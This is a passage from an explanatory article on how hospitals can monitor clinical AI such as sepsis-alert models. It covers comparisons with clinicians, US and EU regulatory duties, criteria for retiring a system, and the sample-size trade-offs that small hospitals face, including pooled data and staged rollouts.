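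To monitor the AI's advantage over clinicians, the hospital also needs new human judgements, which it could get by asking clinicians to assess a random sample of cases without the AI each year. This would show whether a change in the advantage came from the software or the staff.

US law imposes no general duty to measure whether an AI is still accurate at each hospital. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They also generally need new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. Some hospital software falls outside these rules because it doesn't legally count as a medical device.

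The European Union's Medical Device Regulation goes further, requiring manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The EU's AI Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them and keep their logs for at least six months. These AI Act duties do not yet apply in late 2026. For AI in medical devices, they were originally due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028 at the latest.

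A hospital should decide before it starts what would make it switch the system off. Poor calibration alone is a reason to recalibrate. If the system has become worse at ranking patients by risk and retraining doesn't fix this, or if clinicians without the AI are now as accurate, there is little reason to keep paying for it. But a useful model can look less accurate because staff prevent what it predicts. Before retiring a system because its accuracy has fallen, the hospital could withdraw it from randomly selected wards and compare outcomes.

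### Small hospitals

All of this is much easier for a large hospital. Suppose a small one has 5,000 admissions a year, of which 2%, or 100, involve sepsis. Collecting 400 sepsis cases would take four years, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model. If two doctors each had to spend ten minutes reviewing every case, that would add 133 hours of work.

If the alerts would prevent one death a year, waiting four years for a study would mean four preventable deaths. If the alerts don't work, using them straight away wastes staff time and may distract staff from other patients. At the thresholds tested for Epic's second sepsis model, staff would face roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one.

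Serious failures take far fewer cases to detect than small differences. With 30 sepsis cases, which this hospital would see in under four months, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.09 if the true value is 0.85. That is small enough to detect a drop to 0.50, but not one to 0.80. On the same assumption, the delay from such a short silent trial would lose about a third of a life in expectation. The trial seems worth that delay if no similar hospital has tested the system, but harder to justify if several have.

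Small hospitals can also pool their data. Twenty hospitals of this size would see 400 sepsis cases in about ten weeks. The pooled result would measure the AI's average lead over their clinicians, but it could hide a hospital where the AI does badly, and each hospital would still need to check its own threshold. If the short trial goes well, the hospitals could introduce the system in a randomly chosen half first. Comparing the two halves would show whether patients benefit, and those in the first half would get any benefit immediately.
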